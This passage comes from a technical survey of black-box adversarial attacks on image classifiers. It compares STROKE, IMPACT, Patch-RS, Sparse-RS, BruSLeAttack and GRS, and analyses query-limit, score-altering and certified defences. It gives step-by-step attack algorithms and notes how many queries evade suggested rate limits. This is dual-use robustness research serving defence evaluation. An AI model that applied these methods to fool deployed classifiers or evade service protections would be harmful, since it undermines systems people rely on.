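In Patch-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, a square patch becomes harder to move as its colours improve. IMPACT's two phases may avoid this problem because the method refines the colours only after it has settled the positions.

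### STROKE: adding lines, then replacing them

STROKE, the later attack by Gupta and colleagues, has a much simpler search. A stroke is a filled rectangle with six parameters:

$$s = (x_c,\; y_c,\; \theta,\; \ell,\; w,\; c),$$

where $(x_c, y_c)$ is the centre, $\theta$ the angle, $\ell$ the length, $w$ the width and $c$ the colour. The attacker fixes the length and width in advance. In the main untargeted tests, strokes are 24 pixels long, and one pixel wide for the 1% setting or two for the 2% setting. The search therefore has to choose six numbers per stroke, since the colour has three channels.

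The attack minimises the probability of the class that the network predicted for the clean image. In a targeted attack, it maximises the probability of the target class. The untargeted version works as follows:

1. Draw 25 random strokes. Paint each one separately on the current image and query the classifier.
2. Keep the stroke that gives the lowest probability. Return to step 1 to add another.
3. Stop adding strokes once the average coverage over the batch of images reaches the threshold, or the number of strokes reaches its maximum.
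4. Remove one stroke, repaint the others and try 25 random replacements. Accept a replacement only if it lowers the probability below its current value. Then do the same with the next stroke, going through all of them in turn until the queries run out.

The attack ends as soon as the classifier mislabels the image. Step 2 keeps the best of the 25 strokes even if all of them raise the probability, so it can add a poor stroke to the image. Unlike Pixle and RFPAR, though, STROKE can remove that stroke later.

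Covering 1% of a 224 by 224 image takes about 21 strokes and 525 queries. Each round of trying replacements for all 21 strokes takes another 525 queries, so a limit of 10,000 queries allows about 18 rounds.

Gupta and colleagues tested how much replacing strokes helps, using strokes of 18 by 2 pixels on ResNet-50. With an area threshold of 1%, adding strokes alone succeeded on 64.0% of images, and adding and then replacing them succeeded on 84.6%. At 2%, replacement raised the success rate from 95.6% to 99.4%. The version without replacement stopped when it reached the area threshold, so part of the gain comes from searching longer.

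### Results on three networks

STROKE's main comparison uses 500 correctly classified ImageNet images and includes TPA, the learned attack with textured patches from 2020. The table shows untargeted attacks with at most 5,000 queries, and the mean query counts include each failure as 5,000.

| Network | Attack | 1% area: success | Mean queries | 2% area: success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
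| ResNet-50 | STROKE | 90.0% | 1,045 | 96.8% | 700 |
| | IMPACT | 87.2% | 1,236 | 94.2% | 676 |
| | Patch-RS | 82.4% | 1,360 | 89.8% | 982 |
| | TPA | 38.0% | 3,519 | 51.0% | 2,807 |
| VGG-16 | STROKE | 100% | 231 | 100% | 176 |
| | IMPACT | 92.8% | 862 | 94.2% | 841 |
| | Patch-RS | 88.6% | 1,114 | 92.8% | 832 |
| | TPA | 42.2% | 3,416 | 53.6% | 2,686 |
| ViT-B/16 | STROKE | 95.2% | 880 | 93.4% | 851 |
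| | IMPACT | 85.6% | 1,315 | 92.8% | 880 |
| | Patch-RS | 80.2% | 1,457 | 87.4% | 1,052 |
| | TPA | 35.6% | 3,607 | 48.2% | 2,956 |

STROKE had the highest success rate in every setting, and both newer attacks did better than a single square patch. But Gupta and colleagues ran only STROKE themselves for this table and took the other figures from the IMPACT paper, whose tests may have used different images. When they reran Patch-RS on ResNet-50 at 1% with 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 83.3% of images, five points below the quoted figure. STROKE's lead of 2.8 points over IMPACT on ResNet-50 at 1% is therefore too small to show which attack is better. Its leads at 1% on the other two networks are larger and more convincing.

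In targeted attacks, STROKE uses strokes only six pixels long. These are the success rates after 10,000 queries:

| Attack | ResNet-50: 1% | 2% | VGG-16: 1% | 2% | ViT-B/16: 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 31.8% | 43.0% | 71.8% | 80.0% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| IMPACT | 38.4% | 57.8% | 27.6% | 35.4% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Patch-RS | 10.8% | 20.0% | 16.6% | 30.8% | 9.2% | 17.8% |
| TPA | 7.6% | 15.4% | 9.4% | 16.8% | 6.8% | 13.6% |

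IMPACT leads on ResNet-50 and STROKE leads on the other two models. A targeted attack usually has to add evidence for a particular class, and IMPACT's more detailed patches may do this better than plain rectangles. But that would not explain why STROKE did so much better on VGG-16.

Gupta and colleagues also ran three of the attacks themselves against ResNet-50, on the same images and the same NVIDIA H200 processor. They used a 2% area and allowed up to 10,000 queries.

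| Untargeted attack | Success | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

IMPACT took about 100 times as long as STROKE with almost the same number of queries, so nearly all of the extra time went on IMPACT's own calculations. This matters when testing thousands of images on a local model. It would matter much less against a remote service that takes a tenth of a second to answer, because both attacks would spend about 80 seconds waiting and IMPACT would take only 22 seconds longer.

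Larger connected regions may also lose less of their effect when the image is printed or photographed. In a small test with a smartphone camera 20 cm away, STROKE's success rate fell from 99% on the digital images to 46% on the photographed ones, and IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%.

### How much of the image the strokes covered

STROKE applies its 1% threshold, about 500 pixels, to the batch average rather than to each image. That average includes images on which the attack has already succeeded, which get no more strokes. They keep the average low while the attack continues to add strokes to the harder images.

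The VGG-16 results suggest that this matters. At the 1% setting, STROKE succeeded on every image after 231 queries on average. At 25 queries per stroke, that is about ten strokes, or 240 pixels. If all 500 images were in one batch, the average coverage stayed near 0.5%, below the threshold, so the rule didn't limit the area on any image. An image that needed 2,000 queries could have received 80 strokes, covering up to 3.8% of it, unless the separate maximum number of strokes stopped the attack first.

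On ResNet-50, some images reached the replacement phase. In the test of adding strokes alone at 1%, 36% of images were still correctly classified at the end. If the misclassified images received half as many strokes on average as the others, those 36% would each have about 1.5% of their area covered. Under the same assumption, the 4.4% of images still correctly classified in the 2% setting would each have almost 4% covered.

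STROKE's success rates therefore do not come from a fixed limit on the area changed in each image. The attack probably changed less than the nominal area on most images and more on the hardest ones, which determine whether an attack's success rate reaches 90% or 95%.

STROKE also counts queries in rounds, each of which tests at most one candidate per active image, so 5,000 rounds on 500 images may require up to 2.5 million queries in total. After a success, the algorithm as printed keeps testing that image until it has finished the current set of 25 strokes, but doesn't add those queries to the image's count. A later stroke may replace the successful one because it lowers the probability of the true class further, although the classifier could then be right again. The success rate counts images for which the attack found a successful candidate at some point.

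### Scattered pixels with the same area

Gupta and colleagues mention attacks with unrestricted scattered pixels, but they don't compare STROKE with any of them in the paper or its appendix. Results from other papers suggest that scattered pixels would have done better than STROKE, at least on ResNet-50.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on a defence, includes tests of BruSLeAttack on an undefended ResNet-50. With 100 scattered pixels, the attack succeeded on all 200 sampled ImageNet images, after 425 queries on average. With 300 pixels, it needed an average of 160 queries. STROKE, at its 1% setting and with up to 10,000 queries, succeeded on 92.8% of images after 1,469 queries on average. At 100 pixels, BruSLeAttack needed about a fifth of the area and less than a third as many queries as STROKE.

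Results on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. STROKE fooled a ResNet-50 on every image, using an average of 56 queries and a nominal 5% of the image, or about 51 pixels. In the *Random Logit Scaling* tests, BruSLeAttack fooled a ResNet-18 on every image, using an average of 22 queries and 30 pixels.

The gap is widest in targeted attacks on ResNet-50. Vo and colleagues had reported success rates of 97.7% for BruSLeAttack and 94.3% for Sparse-RS with 500 pixels and 10,000 queries. At the same nominal area and query limit, IMPACT reached 38.4% and STROKE 31.8%. The difference was smaller on a vision transformer, where BruSLeAttack reached 86.8%, Sparse-RS 74.3% and STROKE 69.6%.

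These comparisons combine different papers, and two networks called ResNet-50 can have different weights. The Patch-RS results give a rough check on how much this matters. In Croce and colleagues' original untargeted tests on ResNet-50, Patch-RS succeeded on 79.5% of images with a 400-pixel patch, after 2,808 queries on average. In the rerun by Gupta and colleagues, it succeeded on 83.3% with a patch of about 500 pixels, after 2,406 queries. These two networks therefore seem about equally hard to fool with a patch. Vo and colleagues' network may still be easier to fool, but it would have to be much easier to explain a gap of almost 60 points.

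### Spread, structure or search

STROKE's advantage over a square patch could come from spreading the changes over the image, using simple shapes, or a better search procedure. The published experiments change several of these at once.

The best evidence on whether scattering the pixels helps comes from Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, who used the same differential evolution for every shape. They changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels, either scattered or joined in a row, column, diagonal or square. They ran each attack on 100 correctly classified images per network, with up to 30,000 queries. Scattered pixels did best on both ResNet-50 and CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. On CLIP, their targeted success rate rose from 50% with 4 pixels to 68% with 16, while the square's rose from 33% to 50%.

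The scattered attack succeeded more often on these networks, even though it had to search over more numbers, 80 for 16 pixels compared with 50 for the square. The exception was ALIGN, another image-and-caption model, which a square of 16 pixels fooled in 99% of untargeted attacks, more often than scattered pixels did. Botocan and colleagues suggest that squares work well on ALIGN because its image network is convolutional and uses filters of 3 by 3 pixels. But ResNet-50 is also convolutional, so this can't be the whole explanation. They don't report how many queries each success needed, and 16 pixels is a very small area, so their experiment doesn't show which shape is faster to search at 1% of the image.

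STROKE's own tests give mixed evidence on shape. Gupta and colleagues compared pieces that all cover about 36 pixels, at a nominal 2% and with up to 10,000 queries:

| Shape of each piece | ResNet-50: success | Mean queries | ViT-B/16: success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 18 by 2 | 99.4% | 799 | 96.8% | 1,067 |
| Square, 6 by 6 | 93.0% | 1,485 | 96.0% | 1,151 |
| Circle, 6.8 across | 96.8% | 742 | 96.6% | 744 |
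| Ellipse, 13.6 by 3.4 | 95.2% | 795 | 97.6% | 756 |

They conclude from the first two rows that elongated strokes work better than short, thick ones. This is doubtful because circles, which are as compact as squares, needed only half as many queries as squares on ResNet-50 and slightly fewer than the long rectangles. The square and circle runs may also have differed in something other than shape.

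Spreading the changes does not guarantee a gain. On ResNet-50, about 28 small squares in different places did hardly better than one large patch under Patch-RS, which succeeded on 92.4% of images after 1,557 queries. However, each small square has only one colour, while the Patch-RS patch can have a detailed pattern, so spreading the squares may have helped enough to make up for the loss of detail.

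Thinner strokes seem to help when the area is small. On ResNet-50, with a nominal area of 1% and 10,000 queries, strokes of 24 by 1 pixels succeeded on 92.8% of images. Strokes of 18 by 2 pixels succeeded on 84.6%, barely more than the rerun of Patch-RS at 83.3%. With the thinner strokes, the attacker can place about 21 instead of 14 and choose a colour for each.

To separate the three explanations, one would use the same images, the margin as the objective and a hard limit of 500 pixels on every image, and then compare several versions of STROKE:

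- **Free strokes:** the attack as it is, with strokes anywhere in the image.
- **Strokes in one square:** the same strokes inside a single 22 by 22 square that the search can also move, cut off at its edges. The difference from free strokes would measure the benefit of spreading. The difference from Patch-RS would mainly measure the search procedure.
- **Broken strokes:** the 24 pixels of each stroke scattered in a fixed random pattern, which the search moves, turns and colours as if it were a stroke. This version has the same six numbers per piece, so any difference from free strokes would show whether it helps for the pixels to touch.
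- **Single pixels:** 500 separate pixels, replaced one at a time. The search would have to start from a random set, because adding 500 pixels at 25 queries each would take 12,500 queries.

If neighbouring pixels have similar effects, free strokes should do better than broken strokes early in the search. Single pixels might start more slowly but still overtake both, because the attacker can replace one unhelpful pixel without also losing 23 others.

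## How success depends on the query budget, the pixel budget and the defence

Most of the experiments described so far used normally trained networks and one or two budgets. Changing the pixel budget, query limit or training method can affect an attack's success rate more than switching to a rival attack does.

### More pixels

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives the most recent figures for scattered pixels. It tests four attacks on five ImageNet networks at three pixel budgets, with 1,000 images per network. One is Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The other three are white-box attacks. The table gives robust accuracy after Sparse-RS alone and after all four attacks, where an image counts as correct only if every attack failed on it.

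| Network | Sparse-RS: 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | All four attacks: 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal training | 20.0% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 12.7% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 9.5% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50, robust (Salman) | 19.8% | 9.5% | 5.7% | 16.9% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, robust (Wong) | 17.9% | 9.3% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
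| XCiT, robust | 51.2% | 40.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

The developers of the four robust networks trained them to withstand small changes to every pixel. XCiT is a vision transformer.

On the normally trained ResNet-50, Sparse-RS left a fifth of the images correctly classified with 20 pixels and almost none with 100. On XCiT, the larger budget helped much less, and a third of the images were still correctly classified at 100 pixels. Many of these were still vulnerable, because a white-box attack found a successful set of at most 100 pixels for 22.3% of all images after Sparse-RS had failed on them, up from 8.3% at 20 pixels. On the ResNet-50, the share that Sparse-RS missed fell from 5.0% to 1.4%. A larger pixel budget therefore makes more images vulnerable on XCiT, but random search misses many of the successful sets within 10,000 queries.

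Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on clean images, which also affects these figures. One normal ResNet-50 and one robust one both fall to about 20% accuracy when the attack changes 20 pixels, but the attack probably succeeded on a larger share of the images that the normal network had classified correctly before the attack.

XCiT differs from the normal ResNet-50 in both architecture and training. The tests didn't include a normally trained XCiT, so they don't show whether the architecture or the training makes it harder to fool.

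### Training against scattered pixels

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and adjusts its weights so that it classifies the altered images correctly. The attack usually changes every pixel slightly. In 2024, Zhong, Huang and Liu used a sparse attack instead. Their method, sparse adversarial training (sAT), creates the altered images with a white-box attack called sparse PGD, limited to 120 pixels per image. They also trained a variant, sTRADES, based on an older method that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack.

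*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes three CIFAR-10 networks that share the ResNet-18 architecture but were trained differently. The table gives their robust accuracy after a Sparse-RS attack with 10,000 queries.

| Pixel budget | Normal training | Against small changes to every pixel | Against sparse attacks (sAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.0% | | |
| 5 | 6.8% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
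| 10 | 0.1% | 24.9% | 59.2% |
| 15 | | 11.4% | 47.2% |
| 20 | | 7.2% | 35.2% |
| 30 | | 1.0% | 19.5% |

Training a network against small changes to every pixel also helps protect it against changes to a few scattered pixels. An attacker needs about 20 pixels to reduce such a network's accuracy to 7%, compared with five for a normally trained network. Sparse adversarial training (sAT), which trains the network against scattered-pixel changes, helps more. Sparse-RS did about as well against the sAT network with 30 pixels, or 3% of the image, as it did against the normal network with three. However, it still often succeeded against the sAT network with a quarter of the pixel budget used in training.

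Song and colleagues tested their learned attack, RFPAR, on two networks that they describe as adversarially trained. It succeeded on 46.3% of images against a vision transformer, using 1,452 queries on average, and on 57.4% against a ResNeXt101, using 626. Pixle, which copies pixels within the image, succeeded on 34.0% and 42.5%. Both attacks were weaker against these networks, but RFPAR still succeeded more often. It is less certain that the ResNeXt101 was adversarially trained, because the paper they cite for it is about unusual images rather than attacks.

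Song and colleagues calculate that RFPAR would lower the transformer's accuracy from 69.1% to 37.1%. They conclude that it is nearly as effective as a white-box attack, because several white-box attacks left the accuracy at 34.6% to 38.9%. Those attacks change every pixel slightly, so the comparison doesn't show that RFPAR comes close to the best white-box attack that changes only a few pixels.

The same tests did not include patch attacks on any of these networks, so it is unclear whether adversarial training widens or narrows the gap in success between scattered-pixel and patch attacks.

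### When gradients help and when they mislead

Zhong and colleagues also built sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which tests robustness to scattered pixel changes. It runs two versions of sparse PGD and then Sparse-RS, and counts an image as misclassified if any of the three attacks succeeds.

Results on the sAT network show why such a test needs an attack without gradients. With 20 pixels, the better version of sparse PGD left 75.0% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left 35.2%. A developer who relied on the white-box attack alone would have thought the network more than twice as robust as it was.

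Sparse PGD gives each pixel a continuous weight for belonging to the pixel set. It takes gradient steps on these weights and on the colours, and accepts every step, even when the gradient points the wrong way. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the gradient's prediction of the effect of changing one more pixel with the actual effect. The correlation was −0.29 on the sAT network and −0.13 on the sTRADES network. Both networks had been trained against an attack that follows gradients, so part of their apparent robustness comes from misleading gradients, an effect called gradient masking.

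Predictions from gradients can also be wrong on other networks. On two of the robust ImageNet networks, the 0.1% of pixels with the best predicted effects should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 each, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

The gradient is often a better guide to which changed pixel to restore than to which new pixel to change. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring a pixel and at most 0.12 for changing a new one. The correlation for restoring also helps explain which attack does better. Among 12 CIFAR-10 networks, sparse PGD beat Sparse-RS on the five where this correlation was at least 0.36, and lost on the seven where it was 0.25 or less.

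The same paper uses these measurements to build a new white-box attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS). It swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does, but the gradient influences which swaps it tries:

1. Start with $k$ random pixels in random colours, and compute the gradient.
2. Score every unchanged pixel by how much changing it should lower the margin, and every changed pixel by how little restoring it should raise the margin. Rescale both sets of scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
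3. Draw the pixels to add and to restore with probabilities proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the rescaled score. Use $T = 4$ for adding and $T = 1$ for restoring.
4. Give each new pixel the corner colour that the gradient favours.
5. Keep the swap only if the real margin falls, and compute a new gradient if it does. Until a swap succeeds, avoid proposing the same pixels again.

The number $T$ controls how closely the search follows the gradient. A pixel with a score two standard deviations above the mean is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as a pixel with the mean score when $T = 4$, and 7.4 times as likely when $T = 1$. If the gradient is wrong, the search wastes some queries but never moves to a worse image.

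The next table gives robust accuracy for some of the networks. It also includes GreedyPixel, an attack from 2025 by Hanrui Wang and colleagues.

| Dataset and training | Pixels | Sparse PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small changes to every pixel | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 49.3% |
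| CIFAR-10, changes of small L2 norm | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, normal | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet XCiT, robust | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 58.6% |

GRS was stronger than sAA, or within one percentage point of it, on 17 of the 18 main settings, and it used less than half the computation on most of them. It can't replace a black-box attack, because it needs gradients at every step. Its lead over Sparse-RS on XCiT shows how much random search loses there by choosing pixels without gradients.

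The sTRADES result is harder to explain. GRS did 3.4 points better than Sparse-RS on that network, and the paper doesn't say why, though none of the measurements suggests that the gradient is useful there.

GreedyPixel did badly in these tests. It ranks the pixels once, by their gradients on the clean image, then sets them one at a time in that order. The ranking may be out of date after a few changes, and the attack can't replace a poor pixel with a better one. Although GreedyPixel had access to the target's gradients, the testers also put it at a disadvantage by cutting its list to the first $k$ pixels, so the result doesn't show how well it works with a larger budget.

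### More queries

RFPAR adds a few pixels at a time and stops after a set number of iterations. Song and colleagues ran it on five transformers with a limit of 100 iterations and again with 200:

| Network | Success: 100 iterations | 200 iterations | L0: 100 iterations | 200 iterations | Mean queries: 100 iterations | 200 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 64.1% | 83.4% | 211 | 352 | 613 | 995 |
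| ViT-L | 59.9% | 78.0% | 209 | 355 | 618 | 1,042 |
| ViT-H | 62.2% | 73.5% | 166 | 229 | 582 | 917 |
| Swin-V2 | 46.2% | 69.4% | 352 | 608 | 611 | 1,096 |
| DeiT-B | 60.2% | 84.3% | 249 | 412 | 676 | 1,161 |

The success rate rose by 11 to 24 points, so many of the failures at 100 iterations came from stopping early. But the longer attacks also changed more pixels. If L0 counts colour channels, the average on ViT-B rose from about 70 pixels to 117. The table therefore doesn't show how much the extra queries would have helped with a fixed pixel budget.

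More queries also help when the pixel budget is fixed, but they help less when the attack is already close to its limit. In Vo and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries raised the success rate of Sparse-RS by 14 percentage points with 20 pixels and by 7 with 100 pixels.

After enough steps, restarting the search can fool the network on more images than continuing it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran an earlier version of GRS on 13 CIFAR-10 settings, once for 23,000 steps and twice for 10,000 steps from different starting sets. The two short runs together fooled the network on more images in nine settings, despite taking fewer steps in total. This suggests that greedy acceptance sometimes leaves the search stuck. On the sAT and sTRADES networks, the single long run did slightly better, probably because the search was still making progress after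 10,000 steps.

### Limits on queries

A service can limit how many queries a user sends. Song and colleagues suggest a limit of 400 in a short period for convolutional networks and about 1,000 for transformers and object detectors. They based these limits on RFPAR's average query counts and tested neither.

The average number of queries is a poor basis for such a limit, because a few hard images can raise it a great deal. In Croce and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, Sparse-RS with 50 pixels needed 1,176 queries on average, but half of the attacks succeeded within 150, so a limit of 400 would leave more than half of them unaffected. Fewer than half of the attacks with a 20 by 20 patch would succeed within the same limit, because their median was 438 queries.

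The limit of 1,000 queries for transformers also looks too high. Vo and colleagues' BruSLeAttack fooled a vision transformer on 73.0% of images with 100 pixels and 1,000 queries. Such a limit would be more useful against targeted and label-only attacks, which often need several thousand queries.

Any limit on queries also affects ordinary users. A photo-sorting program might send 1,000 different pictures in a minute, whereas an attacker sends 1,000 versions of the same one. A service can tell them apart by comparing each query with earlier ones. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, mention several systems that look for attacks this way, and argue that such detection forces attackers to use as few queries as possible. That would favour attacks that find a successful image in few queries, even if each query takes longer to compute.

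### Changing the scores

A service can also return altered scores that keep the predicted class the same but hide how close the image is to being misclassified. This interferes with greedy acceptance, which depends on comparing the scores of two images.

*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all logits by a random positive number $m$, drawn anew for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, but the ratio of any two probabilities changes to

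$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" 0.70, "dog" 0.20 and "fox" 0.10, a margin of 0.50. The attacker's next image gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which lowers the margin to 0.30 and is therefore better for the attacker. If $m$ is 1 for the first query and 2 for the second, the attacker sees the margin rise to 0.59 and rejects the better image. An unusually low score misleads the attacker for longer. If $m$ is 0.5 for the first query, the attacker sees a margin of 0.24 and records it as the best result so far. The attacker then rejects the second image even if the service returns its true margin of 0.30.

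Square Attack, which changes every pixel slightly, had a 100% success rate against an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50. The defence lowered this to 59.6% with $m$ between 0.5 and 10, and to 48.5% with $m$ between 0.5 and 1,000. Three older defences, which add noise to the image, the hidden layers or the scores, left the success rate at 75% or more. With the new defence and the wider range of $m$, successful attacks took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without the defence. This is probably because the attack succeeds on easy images before a misleading score stops its progress, and rarely succeeds after that.

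The paper also reports that sparse attacks, which it tested with BruSLeAttack, were significantly less successful. This makes sense, because BruSLeAttack and Sparse-RS use the same kind of comparison to decide whether to accept a change. BruSLeAttack might be affected in two ways, since it also uses each result to decide which pixels to keep later.

Random scaling doesn't stop an attacker who knows about it and uses more queries on each step. On a CIFAR-10 network, using ten times as many queries per step raised the success rate of Square Attack from 40.5% to 55.5% when $m$ was between 0.5 and 10, but only from 36.3% to 42.5% with the wider range of $m$. Random scaling also makes confidence scores less reliable for honest users. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy grew from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

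Dashed Line Defense, by Fu and colleagues, changes the margin by a fixed rule instead. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$. For a true margin $L$ in an interval that starts at $b$, the service returns one of two values:

$$L_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b), \qquad L_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h(L-b).$$

Here $h$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The value the service returns depends on which of many narrow, alternating bands $L$ falls in. A lower true margin gives a lower returned margin on the high branch, as it should, but a higher one on the low branch.

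In an example with $\tau = 10$, $h = 0.3$ and logits as scores, the attacker has an image with a true margin of 8 on the high branch, and the service returns 8.6. He then finds an image with a true margin of 6 on the low branch, and accepts it because the service returns 1.2. His next image has a true margin of 5, but he rejects it because the service returns 6.5 or 1.5, depending on the branch, and both are above 1.2. After that, he accepts only images that already fool the classifier or have a larger true margin than the one he has.

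Fu and colleagues tested this with Square Attack and 2,500 queries per image, on 1,000 ImageNet images that each network had classified correctly. They also tried three adaptive versions. The table shows accuracy under the standard attack and the adaptive version that worked best against the defence.

| Network | Standard attack: no defence | With defence | Adaptive attack: no defence | With defence |
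|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 72.3% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 76.4% | 61.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 81.4% |

Fu and colleagues treat the last column as the defence's worst case, but this adaptive attack is weak even without a defence. An undefended WideResNet-50 still classifies 58.1% of images correctly under it, compared with 1.6% under the standard attack. A better adaptive attack might therefore lower the figures in the last column considerably. With an older defence of the same type, accuracy on WideResNet-50 dropped from 73.4% to 22.2% once the attacker adapted to the defence.

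The tests didn't include scattered pixels or patches, and the theory behind the defence fits them less well. Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary greedy search succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\left\lfloor (\tau-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon \right\rfloor}$$

against a randomised version of the defence. In this formula, $p$ is the probability of the high branch and $\varepsilon$ limits how much one step can change the margin. The image must also start with a margin of at least $\tau$. With $\tau = 6$, $p = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is about 0.05%. But restoring a single pixel raised the margin by 2.4 on average on one normally trained CIFAR-10 network. With $\varepsilon = 2.4$ the bound is 50%, and the true limit for a single step must be higher than the average. The defence may still work against scattered pixels, but this proof gives little reason to expect it on such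 a network.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also avoid randomness, because an attacker can reduce its effect with repeated queries. Their defence computes the gradient of the true margin and adjusts the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would estimate points as far away from it as possible. If $f$ is the true margin and $\tilde f$ the one the attacker sees, the defence solves

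$$\min_{\tilde y} \; \langle \nabla_x f(x), \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \rangle \quad \text{subject to } \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le \xi,$$

where $\hat y$ and $\tilde y$ are the true and returned probabilities. The predicted class must stay the same, and $\xi$ limits the total distortion. Unlike the other two defences, this one requires access to the network's gradients.

Javeri and colleagues report better robustness than earlier defences and no loss of accuracy. Their theorem about attacks that estimate gradients doesn't prove that the defence slows these attacks. It shows only that the defence raises an upper limit on how far such an attack may still be from its goal after a certain number of steps. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the analysis of an older defence. A defence that reverses the apparent gradient could also have much less effect on Sparse-RS than on an attack that takes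 small steps, because the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of replacing a whole pixel.

All three defences leave the predicted class unchanged, so they do not protect against label-only attacks such as SparseEvo and RLGPA. At best, they limit a score-based attacker to using only labels, which still makes the attack considerably harder when the query budget is small.

### Guarantees for pixels and for patches

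When every known attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. A certified defence gives a lower bound, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* notes. Such a defence proves for a particular image that no change within the pixel budget can alter the prediction, however many queries the attacker makes.

For scattered pixels, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced a method called randomized ablation. The classifier sees only $\rho$ randomly chosen pixels, with the rest of the image blank. The defender repeats this many times with different pixels and takes the class with the most votes. If an attacker has changed $k$ of the image's $N$ pixels, a random selection includes at least one of them with probability

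$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{N-k}{\rho} \Big/ \binom{N}{\rho}.$$

The attack can affect only those votes, so a class that had more than $\frac12 + \Delta$ of the votes before the attack keeps its majority. For a CIFAR-10 image with 75 visible pixels and an attacker who can change five, $\Delta$ is 0.32, so the true class needs about 82% of the votes.

A defence against patches can use the fact that the changed pixels lie together. One version of *(De)Randomized Smoothing* has the classifier vote on one vertical band of the image at a time. If the image is 32 pixels wide and a four-pixel-wide band starts at each column, wrapping round at the edge, there are 32 votes. A 5 by 5 patch touches at most eight bands, so it can switch at most eight votes and narrow the leading class's lead by at most 16. If the lead is larger than that, no such patch can change the result.

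This guarantee doesn't apply to scattered pixels. An attacker who changes eight pixels, one in every fourth column, alters all 32 bands and could in principle change every vote, using less than a third as many pixels as the patch contains. PatchCleanser, another certified defence, has the same limitation. It moves masks across the image so that at least one of them hides the whole patch, but no small mask can hide pixels spread over the entire image.

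A guarantee against changes to any 25 scattered pixels also covers a 5 by 5 patch, but it is very hard to obtain. With 75 visible pixels and $k = 25$, $\Delta$ is about 0.85, so the true class would need 135% of the votes. To bring $\Delta$ below one half, the defender would have to show the classifier at most 27 of the image's 1,024 pixels at a time.
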